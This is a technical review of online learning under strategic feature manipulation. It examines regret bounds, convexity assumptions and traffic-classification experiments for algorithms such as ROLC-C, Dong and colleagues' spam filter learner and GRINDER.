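Another difficulty in knowing $b/\gamma_g$ is that recovering the true features requires $\gamma_g$, but inferring $\gamma_g$ from one altered sample requires the true features. Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, prove a version of this for US health insurers, who can raise their payments by reporting extra diagnoses. From a reported diagnosis rate alone, an auditor can derive only a lower limit on an insurer's reluctance to cheat, and these limits can rank insurers wrongly. In one example, two insurers have reluctance parameters of 10 and 30 and true diagnosis rates of 5% and 12%. They report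 10% and about 14%, which gives lower limits of 5 and 3.66. The second insurer is more reluctant to cheat but appears less so because its patients are sicker.

An online learner has an advantage over this auditor because it can change its model and see how the features change in response. Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, study senders with the same linear preferences and quadratic cost. Their learner tries a range of models and fits the strength of the response by least squares, using clean historical data as a baseline. If it has no clean data, it can first collect some under a default model. In Li and colleagues' setting, an all-zero matrix would work as the default, since it gives generators no reason to alter anything.

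This estimate also depends on the flag. If half the flows are malicious and the learner can't tell which, the average shift is half the shift of a malicious flow. The learner then overestimates $\gamma_g$ by a factor of two.

Senders who return many times might also distort the estimate on purpose. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (Güçlü, Bose and Başar, 2026) analyses a related game in which a leader estimates a follower's hidden parameter from the follower's actions. The follower knows the estimation rule and may depart from his immediate best response to mislead the leader. If $C_T$ limits the expected total of his squared departures, up to a constant factor, the leader's best achievable worst-case regret is of order $\max\{\log T, \min\{C_T, T\}\}$. A follower whose limit allows a fixed average departure per round can therefore cause linear regret.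 ROLC-C rules out such behaviour by assuming that generators consider only the current round.

### A wrong manipulation cost

Suppose the true weight is $\gamma_g$ but the learner uses $\tilde\gamma_g$. The reconstructed features are then

$$x_t + \frac12\left(\frac{1}{\tilde\gamma_g} - \frac{1}{\gamma_g}\right) A_t b .$$

In the example at $w = 1$, the true features are $(1, 1.5)$ and the altered features are $(0.375, 0.25)$. A learner that assumes $\gamma_g = 1.6$ instead of the true 0.8 reconstructs $(0.69, 0.88)$, which undoes half the shift. One that assumes 0.4 reconstructs $(1.63, 2.75)$, which overshoots the true features by the whole shift. Overestimating $\gamma_g$ at worst leaves the manipulation in place, while underestimating it can produce an error of any size.

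The effect on training is milder, because the reconstructed features cancel out of the gradient. The wrong value only multiplies the correction term by $\gamma_g/\tilde\gamma_g$. In the example the learner settles at

$$w = \frac{1.2}{1 + \gamma_g/\tilde\gamma_g},$$

which is 0.8 if it assumes twice the true value and 0.4 if it assumes half. Either way it classifies the flow correctly, and its loss is 0.05 above the minimum, compared with 0.45 for ROLC-NC. An error by a factor of four in either direction leads to misclassification.

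On other data, a wrong assumption about costs can lead to many more mistakes. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, study linear classifiers and senders who change their features only if they can cross the decision boundary. For any two different ways of weighting the costs of changing features, they construct data on which some classifier makes no mistakes under one weighting, yet every such classifier is wrong half the time under the other. This is a worst case, because the data depend on the error in the assumed cost. The result also concerns a learner that must choose a single classifier and can't correct it later.

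The quadratic form of the cost may be wrong too. Li and colleagues call it an approximation, since real costs depend on how the network extracts the features. Their features include the minimum, mean and maximum packet length, and a sender usually can't change one without affecting the others. Lin and Zrnic tested the consequences of assuming the wrong form in a simulation with five features. Their method assumed a quadratic cost and quickly approached the optimum when that was correct. When the true cost was proportional to the change raised to the power 2.5 or 3, the method still converged quickly, but to a worse model, and more data didn't remove the error.

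### The regret bound

Let $\kappa$ be the fraction of normal rounds. The theorem for ROLC-C assumes that $C^{(n)}$ and $C^{(m)}$ are both convex in $A$, which is a substantial restriction in the case of $C^{(m)}$, and that they are $Q_n$-Lipschitz and $Q_m$-Lipschitz. With $B = \max(Q_n^2, Q_m^2)$, define

$$S = \kappa Q_n^2 + (1-\kappa) Q_m^2 + 4\tau B .$$

For the step size $\eta = 2Z/\sqrt{ST}$, the theorem gives

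$$\text{Regret}_T \le 2Z\sqrt{S}\,\sqrt{T}.$$

The proof follows the one for ROLC-NC and gives the bound $\frac{\eta}{2}ST + \frac{2Z^2}{\eta}$. At the chosen step size, each term equals $Z\sqrt{ST}$, so the constant $2Z$ in the theorem is correct, although the last line of the published proof omits the 2. If all rounds are normal, the bound reduces to that of ROLC-NC.

In the earlier example of flows with 100 features, $Q_n$ is about 35. For malicious rounds, the correction term can add 20 to the earlier figure of 55, so $Q_m$ is at most about 75. Over 100,000 rounds, half of them malicious, the bound is 0.37 per round without delay and 3.0 per round at $\tau = 10$. The bound of 3.0 is no better than the loss of the all-zero matrix, so the bound for delayed labels is not useful for a run of this length.

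Part of the problem is that the delay term contains $B$, as if every round had the larger gradient. The proof multiplies the lengths of pairs of gradients, and such a product is never more than the average of the two squares. Using this, and counting the stale-gradient term once as in the tighter analysis of ROLC-NC, improves the bound to

$$2Z\sqrt{(1 + 2\tau)\left(\kappa Q_n^2 + (1-\kappa)Q_m^2\right)T}.$$

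In the example, this is 1.7 per round. It falls to 1.0 if only 1% of rounds are malicious, but the published bound stays at 3.0.

For labels that arrive after varying delays, Li and colleagues give ROLC-C-D. It handles late labels as ROLC-NC-D does, but uses the flags to choose the matching gradients. The published bound is

$$2\sqrt2\, Z\sqrt{T\tau_{\max}\left(\kappa Q_n^2 + (1-\kappa)Q_m^2\right) + 4BD_T} + O(1),$$

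where $\tau_{\max}$ is the longest delay and $D_T$ the sum of the delays. The proof supports the smaller constant $2Z$. It also repeats the miscount in ROLC-NC-D, so the bound fails when there is no delay, and replacing $T\tau_{\max}$ with $T$ again corrects it. As before, all but a bounded number of labels must arrive before the end.

### Which regret the theorem bounds

Li and colleagues use external regret for all their algorithms, but the proof for ROLC-C begins by replacing the cost difference in each malicious round as follows:

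$$C(A_t;\hat x_t) - C(A;\hat x_t) \;\longrightarrow\; C^{(m)}(A_t) - C^{(m)}(A).$$

The learner's own terms agree because the generator did respond to $A_t$, but the benchmark's terms differ. $A$ produces the scores $A^\top x_t - A^\top A_t b/(2\gamma_g)$ on the features that arrived. In $C^{(m)}(A)$ the generator responds to $A$ instead, so the scores are $A^\top x_t - A^\top A\,b/(2\gamma_g)$. The rest of the proof is valid for any fixed $A$, so it bounds Stackelberg regret, with normal samples unchanged whatever the model.

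The theorem is false for external regret, as the one-weight example shows. Suppose that identical malicious flows arrive in every round, labels are immediate and $w$ may lie between 0 and 1.5. The assumptions of both theorems hold. With small steps, the two algorithms settle as follows:

| | ROLC-NC | ROLC-C |
|---|---|---|
| Weight $w$ | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Second feature as sent | 0 | 0.75 |
| Scores of classes 1 and 2 | 0.375 and 0 | 0.375 and 0.45 |
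| Prediction | wrong | right |
| Hinge loss | 1.375 | 0.925 |
| External regret per round | 0 | 0.675 |
| Stackelberg regret per round | 0.45 | 0 |

ROLC-C has linear external regret because a weight of 1.5 would have had a loss of 0.25 on the flows it received. But if the learner had used that weight, the generator would have sent a second feature of −0.375, and the loss would have been about 1.94. ROLC-NC has no external regret in the long run because no weight could do better once the second feature is zero, yet it misclassifies every flow. Chen and colleagues proved that such conflicts exist in strategic classification, and here one arises between Li and colleagues' two algorithms.

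ROLC-NC's theorem bounds external regret, whatever the attackers know, while ROLC-C's theorem bounds Stackelberg regret. ROLC-C's total cost is at most $2Z\sqrt{ST}$ above the lowest total cost that any fixed matrix would have had if the malicious generators had responded to that matrix. The bound requires that the generators best-respond to the current model and that the flags and the value of $b/\gamma_g$ are correct.

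If $\gamma_g$ is wrong, the same calculation still bounds the learner's actual cost, provided the assumed cost is convex and Lipschitz. But the benchmark is then evaluated against hypothetical senders with the reconstructed features and the assumed manipulation cost, so the bound no longer shows how the real senders would have responded to another model.

The two bounds use different benchmarks, so comparing them doesn't show how much worse a learner does against a clairvoyant attacker, even though the bounds are close in the example with 100 features and no delay (0.35 per round for ROLC-NC and 0.37 for ROLC-C).

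In their experiments, Li and colleagues use a different baseline, an offline classifier trained on unaltered flows and tested on flows altered in response to it. Its training doesn't account for these alterations, so it can be much worse than the best fixed matrix in the Stackelberg benchmark. An online classifier that matches it could therefore still have high Stackelberg regret.

The change of benchmark also explains why Li and colleagues ask for more information when generators are clairvoyant. Stackelberg regret, unlike external regret, requires the learner to know how its cost would change if senders reacted to a slightly different model. The learner can calculate this from a single altered sample using the flag and $b/\gamma_g$. The later papers *Robust Decentralized Online Learning against Malicious Data Generators and Dynamic Feedback Delays* (Li, Wen and Xia, 2023) and *Robust Decentralized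 Online Learning against Targeted and Untargeted Malicious Data Feature Manipulation* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also give groups of cooperating classifiers separate algorithms for attackers who see outdated models and attackers who see the latest ones.

A learner that doesn't know how senders respond can still drive even its Stackelberg regret per round to zero, but more slowly than one that does. In Dong and colleagues' setting, the learner observes only the altered features and the true label, not the senders' costs. It can still estimate the slope of its response-aware cost by making small random changes to its classifier and observing the resulting losses. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022) gives the resulting Stackelberg regret as order $\sqrt{d}\,T^{3/4}$ for $d$ features, again provided the response-aware cost is convex. Over 100,000 rounds, $T^{3/4}$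 is about 5,600, compared with about 316 for $\sqrt T$.

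## When the attacker's costs help the learner, and when they are unknown

The Stackelberg regret bounds for ROLC-C and for Dong and colleagues' method both assume that the response-aware cost is convex in the model. Whether it is convex depends on what senders want and what manipulation costs them.

### How a response can destroy convexity

When the features are fixed, a linear classifier's score is linear in its weights, so any convex loss of that score is convex in the weights. This convexity is enough to prove bounds on external regret. But if the sender responds to the weights, the features depend on the weights too, and the score is no longer linear in them.

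Take a filter with one feature and one weight $w$, which accepts an email if the score is positive. A legitimate sender has feature 1 and wants a high score. Changing the feature by $v$ costs it $v^2/2$, so its best change is $v = w$. The score becomes $w(1 + w)$ and the hinge loss is

$$\max(0,\; 1 - w - w^2).$$

This loss is zero at $w = 0.62$ and at $w = -1.62$, where the sender pushes its feature below zero and the negative weight and negative feature multiply to a positive score. Halfway between, at $w = -0.5$, the filter rejects the email and the loss is 1.25. The loss is therefore not convex, because a convex function can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends.

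For a spammer with the same feature and the same costs, the hinge loss is $\max(0,\, 1 + w + w^2)$, which is convex.

### Costs that keep the problem convex

Dong and colleagues built a general theorem on this asymmetry. In their model a sender with features $x$ gains the score $\langle w, \hat x\rangle$ and pays $f(v)$ to change its features by $v$. Only spammers manipulate. The cost must be convex, positive for every actual change, and homogeneous of some degree $r > 1$, which means that doubling a change multiplies its cost by $2^r$. Squared distance qualifies, with any positive weights on the features, and so does any other norm raised to a power above 1. Costs may differ from sender to sender. Under these conditions, the response-aware hinge and logistic losses are both convex. The argument has four steps:

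1. The sender's net gain from its best change is $f^*(w) = \max_v \big(\langle w, v\rangle - f(v)\big)$. For each fixed $v$ the expression in brackets is linear in $w$, and the largest of a set of linear functions is convex.
2. The learner's loss depends on the rise in the score, which is larger than the sender's net gain. Suppose the sender multiplied its best change $v^*$ by a factor $\alpha$. Its net gain would be $\alpha\langle w, v^*\rangle - \alpha^r f(v^*)$, and this must be highest at $\alpha = 1$, so $\langle w, v^*\rangle = r f(v^*)$. The cost therefore uses up a share $1/r$ of the rise, and the rise equals $q f^*(w)$ with $q = r/(r-1)$.
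3. The score after manipulation is $\langle w, x\rangle + q f^*(w)$, a linear function plus a convex one, so it is convex in $w$.
4. A spammer's hinge loss is $\max(0, 1 + \text{score})$ and its logistic loss is $\log(1 + e^{\text{score}})$. Both are convex and increase with the score. The average of two filters gives the spammer at most the average of their two scores, and therefore causes at most the average of their two losses.

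Dong and colleagues derive the identity in the second step from Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions. For squared distance, $r$ and $q$ are both 2, so the sender spends half of what it gains.

The fourth step fails if legitimate senders also manipulate. Their hinge loss is $\max(0,\, 1 - \langle w, x\rangle - q f^*(w))$, which falls as the score rises, so a convex score no longer gives a convex loss. Dong and colleagues also have a practical reason to exempt legitimate senders. Without the exemption, the best filter might be accurate only because honest people make the effort to game it. The better filter in Chen and colleagues' example with four groups of senders was of this kind.

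Requiring $r > 1$ keeps the sender's response finite. If the cost is proportional to the distance, a sender facing small weights changes nothing, while a sender facing large weights gains more from every further step than the step costs, so it has no best response. The sender also has no best response when a feature is free to change. With $r > 1$, each further step costs more than the last, so the sender eventually stops.

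### Testing the assumption behind ROLC-C

Li and colleagues' model uses squared distances as manipulation costs, which Dong and colleagues' theorem allows. But in the model, flows of any class can be malicious, and all malicious generators share the same preferences $b$. The paper's formulas are enough to check whether the response-aware cost $C^{(m)}$ is convex.

Assume that the zero matrix lies inside the allowed set, as it does if the set contains every matrix of norm at most $Z$. Near zero all scores are small, so every term of the hinge loss is positive and the loss is linear in the scores. Let $u$ be the vector with $1 - K$ in the position of the true class and 1 everywhere else, where $K$ is the number of classes. The response-aware cost is then

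$$C^{(m)}(A) = K - 1 + u^\top A^\top x - \frac{1}{2\gamma_g}(Au)\cdot(Ab) + \gamma_c\|A\|^2 .$$

The first two terms are a constant and the third is linear, so convexity depends on the last two. Each row $a$ of the matrix contributes

$$\gamma_c |a|^2 - \frac{(a\cdot u)(a\cdot b)}{2\gamma_g}$$

to them. Among rows of length 1, the product $(a\cdot u)(a\cdot b)$ is largest when $a$ points midway between the directions of $u$ and $b$, where it equals $(u\cdot b + |u||b|)/2$. The cost is therefore convex near zero only if

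$$\gamma_c \ge \frac{u\cdot b + |u||b|}{4\gamma_g}.$$

Li and colleagues' default settings are $K = 4$, $b = (1,2,4,8)$ and $\gamma_g = 0.8$, which give $|u||b| \approx 31.9$. The required penalty weight depends on the true class of the flow:

| True class | $u\cdot b$ | Smallest $\gamma_c$, hinge loss | Smallest $\gamma_c$, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 13.4 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 7 | 12.2 | 3.0 |
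| 3 | −1 | 9.7 | 2.4 |
| 4 | −17 | 4.7 | 1.2 |

The default $\gamma_c$ is 0.1, so the assumption fails for every class and for both losses. The cross-entropy figures are a quarter of the hinge loss figures because the slopes of cross-entropy at zero are $u/K$. Cross-entropy has some curvature of its own, but this doesn't help because, with 100 features, some changes to the matrix don't affect the unaltered flow's scores.

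Without convexity, ROLC-C can get stuck. In the earlier example with one adjustable weight, the flow belonged to class 2 and the cost was convex. Suppose flows with the same features arrive in every round but belong to class 1. Including a penalty of $0.1w^2$, the cost is now

$$0.625 + 1.5w - 1.15w^2$$

for weights between 0 and 1.5. This curve is a hill with its top near $w = 0.65$. If ROLC-C starts at $w = 0.5$, it moves down to $w = 0$, where the cost is 0.625. At $w = 1.5$ the cost would be about 0.29, because a large weight provokes the generator into pushing the second feature below zero, which lowers the score of the wrong class. ROLC-C's Stackelberg regret then grows by 0.34 in every round.

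The required $\gamma_c$ is zero only if $b$ points exactly opposite to $u$. The generator then wants to lower the score of its true class and raise all the others equally, so its aim is directly opposed to the learner's. With two classes, this reproduces Dong and colleagues' spammers. A single $b$ can't point opposite to $u$ for more than one class, so Li and colleagues' setting, where every class manipulates with the same preferences, doesn't meet this condition.

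A penalty weight of 13.4 would make the hinge cost convex over the whole allowed set, because the hinge loss is the largest of the sums that can be formed from its terms, and with this penalty each such sum is convex. But any matrix of norm above 0.47 would then have a higher hinge cost than the zero matrix, which has a hinge loss of 3. The hinge cost would also be convex if $\gamma_c$ stayed at 0.1 and the manipulation cost were 134 times as high, but generators would then hardly manipulate at all.

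The theorems for ROLC-C and ROLC-C-D are still correct as conditional statements about Stackelberg regret, but they guarantee nothing at the settings Li and colleagues used in their experiments. The theorem for ROLC-NC is unaffected because it treats the features as fixed. The accuracy Li and colleagues measured for ROLC-C, which was above 90% at the default settings, is also unaffected.

This good performance may occur because the troublesome terms can cancel across rounds. If all four classes are equally common among the malicious flows, the vectors $u$ add up to zero, and the total cost is convex near the zero matrix even though the individual costs are not. With small steps and randomly drawn flows, gradient descent roughly follows the total cost. But Li and colleagues' classes are unbalanced. If 70% of flows belonged to class 2 and 10% to each of the others, and half of all flows were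 malicious, the average cost would still need a $\gamma_c$ of about 3.7.

### Estimating slopes by trial

A learner that doesn't know the senders' costs can still estimate the slope of its response-aware loss by trying small random changes to its filter. Dong and colleagues do this only for spam. Nobody has altered the legitimate mail, so the learner can compute the ordinary gradient from it.

The technique is called gradient descent without a gradient. With one weight $w$, the learner tosses a coin and deploys either $w + \delta$ or $w - \delta$. If the resulting loss is $\ell$, the learner takes $\ell/\delta$ as its estimate of the slope in the first case and $-\ell/\delta$ in the second. On average the estimate is

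$$\frac{\ell(w+\delta) - \ell(w-\delta)}{2\delta},$$

which is close to the true slope, although the learner has observed only one of the two losses. With $d$ weights, it shifts the filter by $\delta$ in a random direction $S$ and uses $(d/\delta)\,\ell\, S$.

The estimates are right on average but very noisy, and a smaller $\delta$ makes them noisier. A larger $\delta$ takes the deployed filter further from the one the learner wants to use. Let $\theta$ be the share of spam, $M$ the largest possible loss, $L$ the largest slope and $R$ the largest length of the weight vector. With the best choice of $\delta$, Dong and colleagues' proof gives an expected Stackelberg regret of at most

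$$LR\sqrt{(1-\theta)T} + 2\,\theta^{1/4}\sqrt{dMLR(R+3)}\;T^{3/4}.$$

(The last line of the published proof omits the 2, which doesn't affect the order of the bound.) The first term is the regret of ordinary gradient descent on legitimate mail. If spam is a fixed share of the mail, the second term dominates. If only about $\sqrt T$ of the $T$ emails are spam, the bound has order $\sqrt d\, T^{5/8}$.

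For example, suppose there are ten features, feature and weight vectors have length at most 1, manipulation costs half the squared distance, and half the mail is spam. Then $M = L = 3$. Over 100,000 emails, $\delta$ is about 0.075, and a gradient estimate can have length 400 even though the true gradient has length at most 3. The regret bound is 1.8 per email, which is worse than the loss of an all-zero filter, and it falls to 0.1 only after about ten billion emails.

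More recent methods for the same kind of feedback achieve regret of order $\sqrt T$, as *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* notes, but they are much more complicated and their bounds grow faster with the number of features. Regret can therefore grow with time at the same rate whether or not the learner knows the attacker's costs.

The method's guarantee holds even if the spammer sees the deployed filter, including the random shift, and responds to it. But Dong and colleagues assume that the choice of which sender comes next does not depend on the learner's choices. An adversary that chose the sender after seeing the coin could invalidate the guarantee. It could send easily caught spam whenever the coin had lowered the weight and hard-to-catch spam whenever the coin had raised it, and the learner would conclude that raising the weight increases its loss, whatever the true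 slope.

### Ruling on many filters from one email

Senders in the models of Li and Dong benefit from any rise in the score. A real spammer mostly cares whether the message is delivered, so they change it just enough to cross the boundary, or leave it unchanged if the boundary is too far away. The spammer's response and the learner's 0-1 loss both jump as the boundary moves, which rules out gradient methods.

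Chen and colleagues designed GRINDER for such senders. The learner doesn't know what a sender wants or what its original features were. It knows only that the sender can move its features by at most $\delta$ and responds to the current filter for immediate gain.

This limit lets the learner evaluate filters it hasn't used. If an email arrives with features $\hat x$, the original lies within $\delta$ of $\hat x$. The version the sender would have written for any other filter lies within $\delta$ of the original, so it lies within $2\delta$ of $\hat x$. If a filter's boundary is more than $2\delta$ from $\hat x$, every possible version falls on the same side of it, and the learner can tell whether that filter would have been right.

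Suppose a filter accepts emails whose feature is above a threshold between 0 and 1, and $\delta = 0.1$. An email arrives with feature 0.62. Whatever the threshold, the sender would have sent an email with a feature between 0.42 and 0.82, so any threshold below 0.42 would accept that email and any above 0.82 would reject it. The learner can therefore work out the loss of 60% of all thresholds from one email. The losses of the other 40% remain unknown, except for the threshold the learner used, if it is among them.

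With more features, each filter is a point in a space of weights, and each email defines two parallel planes in that space. Filters beyond one plane accept every possible version of the email, filters beyond the other reject every version, and the loss of most filters in between is unknown. After every round, GRINDER cuts its regions along these planes. All the filters in a region have the same history of estimated losses, so GRINDER needs only one weight per region, scaled by the region's volume. Like EXP3, it then picks a region at random, favoring those with low estimated losses, and uses a random filter from that region.

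The Stackelberg regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{T\,\log\!\left(\frac{TV}{V_{\min}}\right)\log\!\left(\frac{V}{V_{\min}}\right)},$$

where $V$ is the volume of the whole space of filters and $V_{\min}$ is the volume of the smallest region after $T$ rounds. Chen and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower bound.

Ten features and an intercept give eleven weights. If each weight lies between −1 and 1 and the smallest region is a cube with sides of 0.01, then $V/V_{\min} = 200^{11}$. Over a million emails, the bound is about 65,000 mistakes, or 6.5%, before constants. Running EXP3 on a grid of $200^{11}$ filters would be hopeless, because its bound grows with the square root of the number of filters, whereas GRINDER's grows with the logarithm of the volume ratio. But that logarithm is roughly proportional to the number of features, so with 100 features and the same side length, the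 bound rises to 54%. The number of regions can also become unmanageable, since $2T$ planes can cut a space of $d+1$ dimensions into on the order of $T^{d+1}$ pieces.

A hostile choice of emails can make the bound useless. If the original features follow the halving game, the smallest region can shrink by half in every round. The logarithm of the volume ratio then grows in proportion to $T$, and the bound exceeds the number of emails.

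### Senders who plan ahead

A bulk sender that returns every day may do better in the long run by accepting worse results for a while to mislead the filter. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* deals with such senders by making the learner react more slowly.

Suppose a payoff one round later is worth only a fraction $\phi$ of the same payoff now. The sender may expect to be shut down before long, for instance. Suppose also that payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the learner waits $D$ rounds before it uses any response. Today's email then can't influence the filter for $D$ rounds, and everything the sender could gain after that is worth at most

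$$\frac{\phi^D}{1-\phi}$$

today. A rational sender never gives up more than this to mislead the learner. For $\phi = 0.99$, the limit is 0.66 with a delay of 500 rounds and 0.004 with a delay of 1,000. Delay raised every bound on external regret, but here it deters deception.

A sender that accepts slightly less than its best payoff might still send features far from its best response. The paper therefore strengthens Dong and colleagues' conditions by requiring manipulation costs of degree 2 that curve upwards at least as fast as a quadratic function with fixed curvature $\alpha$. Any response with a payoff within $\varepsilon$ of the best is then within $\sqrt{2\varepsilon/\alpha}$ of the best response. With $\varepsilon = 0.004$ and $\alpha = 1$, this distance is about 0.09.

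The learner runs $D$ copies of Dong and colleagues' method in turn, as in the oldest method for delayed feedback. Each copy plays $T/D$ rounds, so its regret is of order $\sqrt d\,(T/D)^{3/4}$, and the total is of order $D^{1/4}\sqrt d\, T^{3/4}$. Ignoring logarithms, the required delay $D$ is proportional to $1/(1-\phi)$, so the bound doubles when the sender's planning horizon is 16 times longer.

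The logarithms matter in practice. In some runs, the method divides small errors in the observed loss by an even smaller $\delta$, so the paper makes $\varepsilon$ tiny. For $\phi = 0.99$, ten features, 100,000 rounds and the other constants set to 1, the prescribed delay is about 3,600 rounds, so each copy plays only 27 or 28 times. The learner must also know $\phi$ to set the delay. If the sender values the future as much as the present, no delay is long enough.

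### Attackers who only want mistakes

Some attackers have no preferred class and look for the change that does the most damage. This can make the learner's problem easier. If an attacker can replace an email's features with any others from a set of allowed perturbations, a linear filter's worst-case hinge loss is the maximum of convex functions of the weights, one for each perturbation. The loss is therefore convex whether the email is spam or legitimate. The earlier loss was not convex because of legitimate senders' partly helpful manipulation.

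In this case, the learner doesn't need to know which perturbations are allowed. Low external regret is enough, as in purely adversarial games, because the bound for ordinary gradient descent on the features as sent also holds against a benchmark that incurs its worst-case loss in every round.

Ashkezari (2026), in *Robust Online Learning*, counts mistakes instead and asks which classes of classifiers are learnable in this sense. In each round:

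1. the adversary sends a perturbed input;
2. the learner predicts its label;
3. the adversary reveals the clean input and the true label, where the clean input must be one from which the attacker could have made the perturbed one.

The learner pays for its actual mistakes. A benchmark classifier pays 1 whenever some allowed perturbation of the clean input would have fooled it.

The relevant measure is a variant of the Littlestone dimension. Each node of the tree has two clean inputs, one for the branch "pass" and one for the branch "flag", that share at least one allowed perturbation. A class shatters the tree if, for every path, some classifier gives the right label to all allowed perturbations of the inputs on its branches. The dimension $L_U$ is the greatest depth of a tree that the class shatters. If no perturbation is possible, the two inputs at each node are the same and $L_U$ is the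 Littlestone dimension.

If some classifier in the class withstands every perturbation in every round, the best learner makes at most $L_U$ mistakes, and an adversary can force that many. This holds even if the adversary knows all the learner's predictions in advance. Without such a classifier, a randomised learner can achieve expected regret of order at most $\sqrt{T L_U \log T}$, and Ashkezari's lower bound is smaller by only a factor of $\sqrt{\log T}$.

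Perturbations can greatly reduce the Littlestone dimension. Blanchard and Kpotufe give the example of rules that flag at most $k$ items and pass everything else, which have dimension $k$. A blocklist of up to 1,000 exact messages is such a rule, with $k = 1{,}000$. Suppose every spam message belongs to a group of 50 variants, and the attacker can turn any variant into any other in the same group. A blocklist can withstand this only by listing whole groups, and it has room for 20, so $L_U = 20$. A learner that knows the groups blocks all 50 variants as soon as it sees one and makes at most 20 mistakes, while a learner that blocks only the messages it has seen can make 1,000.

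If each group has more than 1,000 variants, no blocklist can hold a whole group and $L_U$ is zero. A learner that lets every message through then has no regret, even though all the spam reaches the inbox, because every blocklist in the benchmark also incurs a loss on every spam message.

For thresholds on a line, perturbations don't help the learner. Suppose the attacker can move a feature by at most $\rho$. The attacker sends the midpoint $m$ of the interval where the threshold can still lie. If the learner predicts "flag", the attacker reveals that the clean input was $m - \rho$ and the right answer was "pass". A threshold that withstands all perturbations of $m - \rho$ must lie above $m$. If the learner predicts "pass", the attacker reveals that the clean input was $m + \rho$ and the right answer was "flag", so the threshold must lie at or below $m$. The halving game continues as before,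 so $L_U$ is infinite for every $\rho$, provided the line extends far enough.

The learner may also be unsure which perturbations are possible. Suppose it has a finite list of $N$ candidate descriptions, one of which is correct, and some classifier withstands all the perturbations that the correct description allows. Ashkezari's learner runs one expert per description and predicts with the majority. It removes every expert that errs, and starts again with the full list when none are left. Each mistake removes at least half the remaining experts, and the expert with the correct description errs at most $L_U$ times, so the learner makes at most $(L_U + 1)\log_2 N$ mistakes. With $L_U = 20$ and 1,024 descriptions, the bound is 210. Wrong descriptions affect the bound only by increasing $N$, even if their own dimension is infinite.

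Ashkezari leaves open whether the learner needs to see the clean input afterwards. For classes of finite Littlestone dimension $d$ it does not, because low external regret on the perturbed inputs is again enough. This gives a bound of order $\sqrt{dT}$. The bound depends on $d$ and not on $L_U$, so the groups in the blocklist example do not improve it.

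## Whether hiding the current model helps

An email provider can often choose how much spammers see of its filter. It can publish the filter, keep it secret, or release each version only after replacing it. Hiding the current version can help because a sender with an old copy prepares for a filter that is no longer in use. Whether it does depends on how abruptly the filter changes and whether the senders it confuses are the ones the provider wants to keep out.

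### The traffic experiments

Li and colleagues tested their algorithms on a recorded trace of 377,526 TCP connections. For each connection, they used 100 features that a sender could change. They sorted twelve kinds of application into the four delay classes. Games and multimedia are in class 1, web and peer-to-peer traffic in class 2, databases in class 3 and mail in class 4.

Each run lasted 100,000 rounds. The simulation picked a random flow in every round and shifted its features by the best-response formula in a random half of the rounds. No real attacker took part, and the simulated generators had exact access to either the old or the current model. The table gives accuracy with hinge loss after learning had levelled off.

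| Algorithm | Attackers' observation lag | Label delay | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROLC-NC | 10 | 10 | 0.91 |
| ROLC-NC | 0 | 10 to 100 | 0.90–0.91 |
| ROLC-C | 0 | 10 to 100 | 0.92–0.93 |
| ROLC-NC-D | 10 or 0 | random, 0 to 20 | 0.88 |
| ROLC-C-D | 0 | random, 0 to 20 | 0.93 |

The F1 scores, which account for the unequal class sizes, were the same. With cross-entropy loss, learning was slower and accuracy was somewhat lower, for example 0.84 for ROLC-NC-D and 0.91 for ROLC-C-D.

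Showing attackers the current model instead of one ten rounds old lowered ROLC-NC's accuracy by at most about one percentage point. With random label delays, the reported accuracy didn't change. Knowing how attackers respond made more difference. ROLC-C made about two fewer errors per hundred flows than ROLC-NC, and ROLC-C-D made five fewer than ROLC-NC-D. Still, ROLC-NC is just gradient descent with late labels, so ordinary retraining on altered flows handled most of the simulated manipulation.

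ROLC-C lost its advantage when labels were very late. With hinge loss, both algorithms performed stably up to a delay of 100 rounds and then declined, and ROLC-NC did slightly better from 200 rounds onwards. Li and colleagues don't explain this reversal, but it's possibly because ROLC-C's gradients change faster as the model changes. In the earlier example with one adjustable weight $w$, the slope is $1.25w - 1.5$ for ROLC-NC and $2.5w - 1.5$ for ROLC-C. A late gradient is therefore further from the current one for ROLC-C, so ROLC-C can overshoot more easily.

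Li and colleagues also varied the manipulation cost weight $\gamma_g$ from 0.05 to 1.6 in tests where attackers saw the current model. All the algorithms were more accurate at higher weights, because the generators then stayed closer to their true features.

For comparison, Li and colleagues trained one fixed classifier on the true features of all the flows. Its accuracy on unaltered flows was about 0.93, only 0.01 above ROLC-C's average. When half the flows in a stream were manipulated in response to it, it did much worse than the online algorithms. At $\gamma_g \le 0.4$ it misclassified nearly every manipulated flow, so making manipulation easier could hardly lower its accuracy further.

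Li and colleagues didn't train a fixed classifier to expect manipulation, so their experiments don't measure the online algorithms' Stackelberg regret. They also published results for only two observation lags, 0 and 10. They say in the conference version that they ran experiments with other lags but omitted them for lack of space, and the extended version doesn't include them either.

### How far the model moves in ten rounds

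The small effect of a ten-round lag is what the algorithm's step size would lead us to expect. As in the proof of the regret bound, each update moves ROLC-NC's matrix by at most $\eta Q$, so in $\xi$ rounds it moves by at most $\xi\eta Q$. Inserting the step size from the theorem gives

$$\|A_t - A_{t-\xi}\| \le \frac{\xi Z}{\sqrt{(1/4+\tau)\,T}} .$$

The gradient bound $Q$ cancels. With $\tau = 10$ and $T = 100{,}000$, the matrix moves by at most $Z/1{,}012$ per round, so an attacker with a ten-round lag sees a matrix that differs from the current one by at most 1% of $Z$.

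Because of this error, the attacker shifts the features by $A_{t-\xi}\,b/(2\gamma_g)$ instead of $A_t\,b/(2\gamma_g)$. With $Z = 1$ and the default preferences and costs, the shift can have length 5.8, but the lag changes it by at most 0.057. The hinge loss for four classes changes by at most $\sqrt{12}\,Z$ per unit change in the features, so the lag changes the learner's loss by at most 0.2 per round in either direction. The all-zero matrix has a loss of 3, so 0.2 is small but not negligible. Reaching that bound would require every gradient to have the maximum length and point the same way. If the gradients pointed in random directions, the matrix would typically move about a third as far in ten rounds.

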